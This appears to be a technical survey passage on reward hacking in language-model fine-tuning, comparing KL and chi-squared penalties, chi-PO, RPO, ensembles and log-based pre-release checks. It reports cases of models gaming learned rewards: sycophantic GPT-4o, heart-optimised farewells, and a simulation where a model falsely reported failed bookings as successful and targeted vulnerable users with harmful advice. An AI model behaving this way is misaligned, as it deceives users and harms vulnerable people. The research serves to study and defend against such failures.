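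The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting model except that it assigns a total probability of c/t to responses scoring above t. These responses add at least c to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the starting model's probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

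Suppose an output from the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives probability 0.001 to scores above 10,000 raises the average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of 0.02. A policy that gives probability 0.00001 to scores above a million raises it by at least as much, at a divergence of 0.0003. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so the policy gets a high average score from the classifier but is hardly better than the starting model. If the errors are normally distributed, the same construction requires a larger divergence as t grows.

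Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and the classifier makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to overrated mediocre responses, so selecting for high scores yields no improvement.

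Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. A targeted search for text that one of the models scores too highly found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases. Since the tails seem light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues observed come from a dependence between error and quality.

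The heavy-tail result doesn't apply to a classifier whose score stays between 0 and 1, because no response can add more than its own probability to the average score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Ordinary reward hacking can still occur. In the running example, mixing "always c" in equal parts with the logging policy raises the classifier value from 0.53 to 0.74 and lowers the true value from 0.53 to 0.31, at a KL divergence of 1.6. The protection disappears if the developer uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward, since log-odds have no upper limit. A score of 0.95 becomes 2.9, and 0.999999 becomes 13.8. Scores from the Bradley-Terry model are also unbounded.

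### Hearts, thumbs and simulated users

Evidence from real products is scarcer and harder to interpret. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards (weighted 0.7 and 0.3) but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart classifier. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

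| Weight on hearts | Average heart score | Change in users' hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the model began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", sometimes in every turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often leave one when a pleasant conversation ends. But adding an unprompted farewell doesn't make a conversation go well. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

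The farewells explain little of the 28% gain. Even if every "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, the increase in farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the responses.

If the true quality r is the chance of a heart, the overall result isn't reward hacking, because users did give more hearts. But hearts measure only part of what makes a response good. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, although this score comes from another classifier, not from users. Han and colleagues also found that the heart classifier was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. They limited the damage by trying several weights, and regard a complete solution as an open problem.

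*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, reports a more negative conclusion about classifiers that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. Users tended to give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up classifier scored long answers higher than questions. Many also gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After an experiment failed, the team stopped optimising the classifiers' scores directly through reinforcement learning and kept them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

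OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because of this behaviour. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

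In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

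Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. As with the hearts, new user ratings agreed with the training signal, so they couldn't expose the signal's weakness.

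A simulation allows a more controlled test of how far this can go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held new conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated it, and the team then trained it on the best and worst conversations. The simulated users didn't change during training, so they acted like a frozen classifier scoring fresh samples.

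Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use and gave good ratings when it encouraged those urges, so the model learned to do that.

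Since few real users would reward such advice, the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice while treating the other 98% appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility. The simulation doesn't show how common such users are or how easy they are to recognise in real conversations. But the harm would barely change an average. If quality falls from 1 to 0 for 2% of users, the true value drops by 0.02, which a slight improvement for everyone else would offset.

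The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove training conversations it judged harmful stopped the lies in the booking task, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same after training as before. Models trained with the extra safety data scored as safer on these benchmarks but still gave harmful advice in the therapy conversations.

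## Penalties that limit how far the model moves

Developers usually try to prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the reference model, the model that fine-tuning starts from. Training maximises the classifier value minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure is the KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence protects better against a classifier's errors on rare responses.

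### Exponential and linear policies

Let w be the new policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. If the reference model also generated the logged responses, w is the importance weight. The KL divergence is the average of log w over the new policy's responses, while the chi-squared penalty uses the average of w itself, which is the coverage coefficient C. Statisticians define the chi-squared divergence slightly differently, such as (C − 1)/2, but in training the difference only rescales β.

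Because of the logarithm, the KL penalty grows much more slowly than the chi-squared penalty as responses become rarer. In the running example, "always b" has a KL divergence of 1.2 and a C of 3.45, while "always c" has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a C of 100. Switching from b to c therefore multiplies the KL penalty by less than four, but the chi-squared penalty by 29.

With a KL penalty, the best policy is

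π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The growth in a response's probability is exponential in its score. With the penalty β·C, a small increase in the probability of a response changes the objective at a rate of r̂ − 2βw. At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every response the policy uses, because otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. Calling the common rate λ gives

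π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / (2β).

Here a response's probability grows only linearly with its score, and responses that score below λ get zero probability. Reward-weighted fine-tuning converges to this policy if the developer first subtracts λ from every score and sets negative results to zero.

The table shows both penalties in the running example, with the logging policy as the reference model.

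| Penalty | a | b | c | Classifier value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| KL, β = 1 | 68% | 31% | 2% | 0.538 | 0.525 |
| KL, β = 0.2 | 55% | 38% | 7% | 0.571 | 0.508 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 29% | 33% | 38% | 0.703 | 0.382 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 58% | 39% | 3% | 0.553 | 0.526 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.017 | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.645 | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.005 | 0% | 63% | 37% | 0.730 | 0.414 |

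With the KL penalty, even the best β raises the true value by less than 0.0001, and any β below about 1.4 makes the policy worse than the reference model. The chi-squared penalty improves on the reference model for any β above about 0.0145, but its best result, 0.533, is far below the 0.6 of "always b". At smaller values of β it also allows reward hacking, though less than KL does. When the classifier value is 0.70, the true value is 0.45 with chi-squared and 0.38 with KL.

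A developer can use either penalty with a frozen classifier and fresh samples. For KL, the developer subtracts β log w from each response's score before the policy-gradient update. For β·C, the developer subtracts 2βw instead, because changing the policy changes both how often a response appears and the ratio w itself.

### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

The chi-squared penalty works better because C also appears in the bound on the classifier's error. If ε is the classifier's root-mean-square error on the log, its average error on a policy's responses is at most ε√C. Huang and colleagues use a version of this bound to prove a guarantee for training on comparisons, and the same steps work for a fixed classifier.

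Let π̂ be the policy with the highest V̂(π) − βC(π), and let π* be any policy to compare it with. For any β above zero,

ε√C ≤ βC + ε²/(4β),

because the right side minus the left is a square. The penalty therefore covers the classifier's possible error on π̂, apart from a constant:

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε√C(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − βC(π̂) − ε²/(4β).

Since π̂ has the highest penalised value, replacing it with π* on the right can't increase that side. Applying the error bound to π* then gives

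V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β).

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, so the log only needs to cover π* well. The second term grows with β because a stronger penalty discourages even good changes, and the third grows as β shrinks because the policy can exploit more errors. The best choice is β = ε/(2√C(π*)), which gives a shortfall of at most 2ε√C(π*).

In the running example, ε is 0.085 and "always b" has a C of 3.45, so the shortfall is at most 0.32. The guaranteed true value is therefore only 0.28, about half the reference model's. With the recommended β of 0.023, the policy reaches 0.53. The guarantee is loose for the same reason as the error bound it is based on.

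The trained policy's true value can be at most σ²/(4β) below the reference model's, where σ is the standard deviation of the classifier's error on the log. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.018, so the trained policy's true value is at least 0.507. A developer who mainly wants to avoid making the model worse can use this bound to choose β without knowing the coverage of a better policy.

Both results require an estimate of the classifier's error against true quality, which ordinary yes/no labels don't directly provide. A larger log makes that estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the error of a frozen classifier. Both results also assume that training finds the best policy under the penalty and that the reference model generated the logged responses. If another system generated them, staying near the reference model doesn't guarantee that the log covers the new policy's responses.

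### Why KL can't give the same guarantee

The heavy-tail argument against KL penalties doesn't apply to scores between 0 and 1, but the penalties can still fail with such scores. Huang and colleagues show this with an example that has one common response of quality 0.5 and two rare responses, of quality 1 and 0, that the classifier may confuse with each other.

With 1,000 comparisons, each rare response has a probability of 0.0005 under the reference model. At β = 0.072, the KL policy gives the worthless rare response and the common response equal probability, about half each, and the policy's true value is 0.25. A larger β reduces this error but leaves more probability on the other worthless responses. The KL policy's highest true value at any β is 0.47. The chi-squared policy reaches 0.499 at β = 0.125 and still has 0.493 at β = 0.01, so its true value depends much less on the choice of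 β.

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt that makes a large β more harmful. For this version they prove that, with constant probability, the KL policy falls short of a well-covered policy by at least a constant divided by log n, whatever the value of β. With a suitable β, the chi-squared policy's shortfall is at most of order 1/√n. Halving an error that falls as 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, while halving one that falls as 1/√n requires only four times as many.

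The two penalties also limit individual responses differently. If rewards range from 0 to R, a policy trained with the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). When Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties, the limit is of order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

The chi-squared penalty can become very restrictive for long text. Under the normal model for 200-token responses, C grows from 7 at s = 0.1 to 66 million at s = 0.3, while the KL divergence, 100s², grows only from 1 to 9. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty β·C with β = 0.017 keeps C at or below 60 and s below about 0.14. This keeps the error bound meaningful but may prevent much of the improvement the developer wanted. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 allows a divergence of up to 10, at which C would be 485 million.

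C is also hard to measure for long text, because a few responses with very large ratios dominate the average. A sample of a few hundred responses will usually make the policy look much closer to the reference model than it is.

### χPO changes one line of DPO

DPO has a KL penalty built in. Solving the formula for the best KL policy for the score gives

r̂(x, y) = β log w + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log w and trains the policy on the comparisons.

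The method that Huang and colleagues propose, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w. Its loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ is

−log σ(β[w₊ + log w₊ − w₋ − log w₋]),

where σ is the logistic function. The method also clips the quantity inside σ to keep extreme ratios from dominating. The term w comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from an added KL penalty, which is necessary because the best policy under chi-squared alone can give some responses zero probability, and their scores can't then be recovered from the policy. The proof works with any positive weight up to 1 on the KL part.

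With the extra term, the policy can represent a strong preference while moving less. Suppose one response has a reward 5β higher than another whose probability hasn't changed. DPO has to make the better response 148 times more likely than before, while χPO makes it about 4.5 times as likely. For responses that become less likely, w soon becomes negligible, so χPO behaves much like DPO.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives χPO the same kind of guarantee as the fixed-classifier argument. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all comparison policies π* at once, the shortfall is at most a constant times

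M e²ᴿ √(C(π*) L/n) + βC(π*) + M² e⁴ᴿ L/(βn), with L = ln(|Π|/δ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the range of the true rewards. χPO learns the rewards from the comparisons and its error shrinks as n grows, so the classifier's error no longer appears as a fixed ε.

The theorem requires preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. It also requires realisability, which means that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the best policy for the true rewards under the combined penalty. Finally, it assumes that the scores implied by any candidate policy, β(w + log w), differ by at most M between two responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues note that a developer can measure and control M, for example by clipping. The theorem is still far from giving a useful number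 for a language model, because L is very large for a model with billions of parameters and e²ᴿ is about 22,000 when R is only 5.

Choosing β is also difficult, because the value that gives the best bound depends on C(π*), and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data. A β chosen without knowing C(π*) still gives a guarantee for every π*, but the bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

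The guarantee also holds only if responses can be ranked on a single scale of quality. Users may prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one, which no set of scores can express. Huang and colleagues prove that with such general preferences, no algorithm can guarantee good results if the log is only known to cover one good policy. They propose a version of χPO that trains against its own earlier policies, but it requires broader coverage.

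The χPO experiments used a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows the percentage of summaries that beat a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

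At the usual setting for DPO, a β of 0.05 and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is smaller than the standard errors. χPO tolerates a weak penalty or long training much better than DPO, though it also lost eight points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. The paper describes this as robustness over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in these results differ only by a factor of ten.

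χPO's penalty is also stronger than DPO's at the same β, because it adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence, or with a larger β for DPO, would show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the penalty rather than its strength.

### Adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO

Another remedy is to combine the DPO loss with ordinary likelihood training on the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this regularized preference optimization (RPO) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

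They illustrate it with a single comparison and three possible responses. Users prefer one response to another, and the third, which is worthless, isn't in the log. Any policy that never gives the rejected response minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives the worthless one half the time. The added loss rewards a high probability for the preferred response, so the best policy under the two losses combined always gives that response.

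The method comes from a pessimistic objective, which scores each policy under the reward model that makes it look worst, with a penalty for reward models that fit the comparisons badly. Training looks for the policy with the best score. Liu and colleagues prove that this policy's shortfall decreases as 1/√n and depends on how well the log covers the comparison policy alone. Their measure of coverage counts only errors that some reward model in the allowed class could make, so it can be much smaller than one based on probability ratios.

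Finding this policy directly would be impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, so that the opponent chooses a reward model first and the policy responds to it. The familiar KL formula then gives the policy's best response, and the problem reduces to DPO plus the fine-tuning loss. The reversal is valid if the class of reward models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the class is also in the class, or if a slightly weaker condition holds.

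Huang and colleagues object that neural networks don't meet this condition. Their counterexample uses the two rare responses again, with a class of only two reward models that disagree about which response is good. If neither response appears in the log, the comparisons can't separate the two models. The fine-tuning loss can't either, because the two corresponding policies give every logged response the same probability. Training can therefore choose the wrong model, in which case the KL formula puts too much probability on the worthless response. χPO can choose the same wrong model, but its nearly linear policy limits how much probability that response gets.

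Liu and colleagues don't discuss χPO, but they state the convexity condition and say that linear and Lipschitz-continuous reward models satisfy it. A Lipschitz-continuous function's output can't change faster than a fixed rate. The set of all such functions is convex, but the set that one neural network can represent generally isn't, so the objection to the guarantee seems right. The counterexample doesn't show that RPO fails in practice, though, because it uses a class of only two reward models, which is much less flexible than a real network.

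The experiments used two models with about seven billion parameters each. With GPT-4 as judge, RPO won 56% and 54% of comparisons with DPO, based on 150 prompts for each model. The standard error is about four points, so neither result alone is clear evidence that RPO is better. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and only from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

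Liu and colleagues also report that preferred responses keep a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, and they take this as evidence that RPO reduces overoptimisation. This evidence is weak because the added loss trains the model to keep that probability high. Reward hacking concerns the quality of what the model writes, which the probability of logged responses doesn't measure.

### Cautious scores from several classifiers

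The KL and chi-squared penalties discourage unusual responses even when the classifier scores them correctly. A more selective approach subtracts an estimate u(x, y) of the classifier's uncertainty from each score. If u is always at least as large as the classifier's actual error, the policy with the highest average of r̂ − u has an average true reward that falls short of π*'s by at most twice the average of u under π*. The proof is the same as for other pessimistic methods.

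A common way to estimate u is to train an ensemble of classifiers, for example on different random samples of the labels, and measure how much their scores disagree. The cautious score can be the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or the lowest score. In the running example, subtracting more than 0.35 from c's score of 0.95 puts c below b, if the classifiers agree about b.

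This works only if the classifiers disagree about c. If they all learned that a cheerful tone means approval, they will all score c highly and u will be small. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members can share errors. A developer who has only one frozen classifier, without its training labels, can't build such an ensemble.

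Uehara and colleagues apply cautious scores to diffusion models, which generate images or other data by gradually removing noise. Their 2024 paper, *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, considers problems such as designing DNA sequences when only a fixed set of measured examples is available. The method lowers the learned reward outside the region those examples cover, which protects against false high scores, and keeps the new model close to the pretrained one, which helps keep the designs valid. The two parts have similar roles in language models, where staying close to the pretrained model helps keep responses fluent, but a fluent response can still get a falsely high score from the classifier.

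### When caution gives misleading results

A conservative method can do well even if its reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues found that offline methods could learn good and safe behaviour from logs where every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. They attribute this to pessimism, which favours staying within the logged behaviour over the long term, and to how people collect the data. If the log mostly contains good behaviour, staying within it is already a good strategy.

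Their explanation depends partly on tasks with many steps, where one action can lead to situations missing from the log. With a single response per prompt, only the part about staying close to the logged data applies. In the running example, training with a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 on the negative of the true approval rates lowers the true value only from 0.525 to 0.506. With rewards of zero, the policy doesn't change. Good results after conservative training are therefore not evidence that the classifier is accurate. A developer can check whether the classifier's scores contributed to the results by repeating the training with constant or shuffled scores.

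*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), makes the more worrying claim that caution during offline training worsens later reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further on GSM8K problems, using fresh samples and the average score of three small reward models. They measured damage by dividing the score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adding up the positive gaps over the run.

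The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. Sahoo and colleagues report this as a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. But three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six, so this correlation can't be significant at that level. They report no repeated runs and call for tests with more values of β and other models.

The damage measure is also doubtful. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001. Any later correct answer would produce a huge negative gap, which the damage measure does not count. The low damage at β = 0.31 may therefore come from the division rather than from less reward hacking. The gaps were mostly negative, which means accuracy rose more than the score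 relative to their starting values, but the paper interprets them the other way round.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's output less varied and moves it away from the reward models' training data. But entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same for all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and the outputs at high β were slightly closer to the training data. The proof in the paper's appendix also ends with the conclusion that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The reward models did disagree more at high β, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 versus 1.80. The penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

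A simpler reason not to rely on an earlier conservative stage is that a penalty limits movement only from its current reference model, and developers often use the result of one stage as the reference for the next. With a KL penalty and the same classifier, two stages at β = 0.2 produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, because the exponential factors multiply. In the running example, the true value falls from 0.525 to 0.508 after the first stage and to 0.382 after the second. If the second stage kept the original model as its reference, the true value would stay at 0.508.

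## Checking a trained model against the log before release

Before releasing a model, a team can evaluate it on log entries held out of training. Training cannot have selected the model because its estimate on those entries was high by chance, but the log still contains only reactions to the old system's responses.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) shows how limiting this is for chat. It compares five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful, on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's judgements were used in place of human ones. Using only the logging policy's responses, self-normalised importance weighting put 38% of pairs of policies in the right order, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but accuracy only reached 47%. After smoothing,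 a high effective sample size is weak evidence of accuracy, because setting every weight to 1 would raise it to 100% but give every policy the logging policy's average score. Sampling new responses from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge put 94% of pairs in the right order.

### Logged human rankings

A log with rankings contains more information per prompt. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the logging policy produces an ordered list of K responses to each prompt and that a person then reorders them by preference. It defines a policy's value as the chance that the first response in the policy's own list is the person's favourite. This differs from the true value V, because if all the responses in a list are equally good, the chance is 1/K whether they are excellent or useless.

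One estimate, the direct method, averages the predictions of a reward model fitted to the logged rankings. Inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimate work as before, but with weights for whole lists. Bhargava and colleagues improve on these two by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order. The weight then only has to compare the probabilities of the set S of responses:

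V_set = (1/n) Σ [ν(Sᵢ) / ν0(Sᵢ)] · π(favouriteᵢ | Sᵢ).

ν is the probability that the new policy produces the set, and ν0 is the probability that the logging policy does. The last factor is the new policy's probability of picking the favourite from the set. If the person ranks all seven possible responses, there are 5,040 possible orders but only one set, so every weight is 1.

In simulations with seven possible responses, the doubly robust version of this estimate had the lowest error when the reward model had the right form. When noise in its inputs made the reward model wrong, the direct method did worse than the weighted estimates, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy. Bhargava and colleagues also tested the methods on 500 prompts from Nectar, which has seven responses to each prompt from various language models. They treated Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures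 of Phi3 and Llama 3. Weighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary propensity scoring was the least accurate for every list length. With two responses, the direct method did well because the two were usually about equally good, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right.

But in this test, Phi3 and Llama 3 only assigned probabilities to the seven existing responses and did not write their own. The results therefore support the method for systems that choose from a fixed list, such as prepared customer-service replies. A chatbot would almost never produce exactly the logged set, so the weights would again be close to zero or enormous.

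People may also rate only the conversation as a whole, which leaves even less information about each response. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides a final rating among the steps that led to it, giving similar steps similar shares. The method was tested on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system and simulated visual question answering, so it's unclear how well it would work for chat.

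### Predicting live reactions

A classifier trained on the log can score new responses without importance weights. Han and colleagues tested whether their heart classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. Ten past versions of Meta's model, none directly optimised for hearts, each answered the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average classifier score and the change in hearts during its live test was 0.95.

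With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the models are independent. The classifier was less accurate on individual responses, scoring a random response with a heart above a random one without in 85% of cases. Averaging scores over thousands of responses removes much of this noise, but not errors shared across a model's responses.

A classifier that is accurate across ordinary candidates may still be inaccurate for a model trained against it. In the running example, suppose that ten candidates mix a and b in different proportions but all write c 1% of the time. The classifier overrates each of them by 0.0085, so its scores correlate perfectly with true value. But the policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 writes c 38% of the time, and the classifier overrates it by 0.32. Comparing the ten candidates did not reveal this problem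 because they all wrote c equally often.

Han and colleagues' two optimised models provide a small test of this. Relative to the baseline, their average heart scores rose by 18% and 33%, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The classifier may have overestimated both gains, but the published confidence intervals for the live changes, about 1–19% and 19–37%, include the predictions. The score put the models in the same order as live hearts did, but it did not reflect the drop in helpfulness or the unprompted farewells. Han and colleagues recommend using the score alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because it mainly measures how positive the tone is.

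### The Wordle experiment

A log might still reveal hacking indirectly, through how a new policy differs from the old one. Roussel (2026) tested this in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word.

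The logging policy chose from 156 words and guessed at random 15% of the time, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001. Roussel calls this minimum the exploration floor. Roussel logged 2,000 games and calculated the importance weights exactly. True quality depended on solving games quickly, while the flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones.

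Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, including one without a KL penalty. Roussel therefore wrote a script that collected yellow tiles and fine-tuned the model on the script's guesses. One of the resulting hacking models solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53% for the model it started from, so a team that tracked only this share would have seen an improvement. But it solved them more slowly, so true quality fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

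The table shows the effective sample size as a share of the log, the share of each model's guesses at the exploration floor, and the flawed reward, both as estimated from the log and as measured in new games.

| Model | Effective sample size | Share at floor | Estimated reward | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as good as the logging policy | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no hacking | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
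| Worse on reward and quality | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better on reward and quality | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Higher reward, quality unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimates were off by less than 0.02 when the effective sample size was above 0.05, the limit Roussel had set in advance. This accuracy was enough to reject the worse model without playing new games, since the logging policy's reward was 0.396. Below the limit, some estimates were right and others were far off, and there is no way to tell which from the log.

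All three hackers had an effective sample size of 0.00, but the best honest improver also fell below the limit, to 0.03. A loss of coverage therefore shows that a model has changed but does not establish that it is hacking. Roussel also compared one hacker with a benign model whose importance weights had similar variance. None of six statistics based on the weights, including the effective sample size, met the preset standard for detecting hacking rather than distance.

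The share of guesses at the floor looks more promising, because it was at most 0.05 for benign models and 0.15–0.16 for hackers. But it was not one of the six statistics in the matched comparison. It was also the same, 0.12, for the model whose quality did not change and the model that got worse. Roussel first classified the unchanged model as a hacker, then withdrew that classification when two repetitions found almost no change in quality.

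The pattern may also come from how Roussel built the models. All the hackers copied scripts that exploited the same flawed reward, while the improver learned from the same kind of script as the logging policy's ancestor. A hacker that exploits common words could have a low share, and a good player with unusual preferences could have a high one. Roussel describes the work as exploratory and ran the log evaluation with one random seed. Applying the idea to chat would need a different measure, because nearly every long response has a tiny probability under the old model.

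### A practical order of checks

Coverage is a sensible first check because it needs no new labels. A team can compute importance weights on the log for the model that generated it. These should all equal 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan got only 26% for a copy of their logging policy, and attribute this to unreliable recomputed probabilities. A result like this means that estimates for other models can't be trusted.

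The team should check the effective sample size for the new model before any smoothing. Landesberg and Narayan add a measure of how typical the logged responses are for the new model. They find the average token probability that 90% of the new model's responses reach, then calculate the share β of logged responses that also reach it. They recommend relying on the log only if β is at least 70%. In their tests, only near-copies of the logging policy passed, and β was 19–49% for policies that differed meaningfully from it.

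Passing this test isn't enough. The lower bound on the standard error contains the factor 0.9/√β, which is only about 2 at β = 0.19. The total reported increase is 24 to 61 times, so most of it apparently comes from uneven weights among the typical responses. In the running example, "always b" has a β of 29% and "always c" has a β of 1%, so the test rejects the best policy along with the worst. A policy that answers c half the time and otherwise behaves like π0 has a β of 100%, although its true value is only 0.31. Its coverage is poor, as its effective sample size of 4% shows. If coverage is good and the log contains real feedback, the team can reject a bad model without showing it to anyone. On a rescored log, the team can estimate only the classifier value, even with perfect coverage.

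Next, the team can sample responses from the old and new models to the same prompts and score them with an independently trained grader. The grader should have different training labels and preferably a different base model from the reward classifier, and the team shouldn't use it for training or for choosing the best checkpoint. If the classifier's score rises while the grader's falls, the policy has probably exploited an error in the classifier that the grader doesn't share. This comparison can't reveal errors that both make, such as favouring long or flattering answers. The team also needs to calibrate the grader's scores against trusted labels. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, because they accounted for sampling noise but not for the judge's bias.

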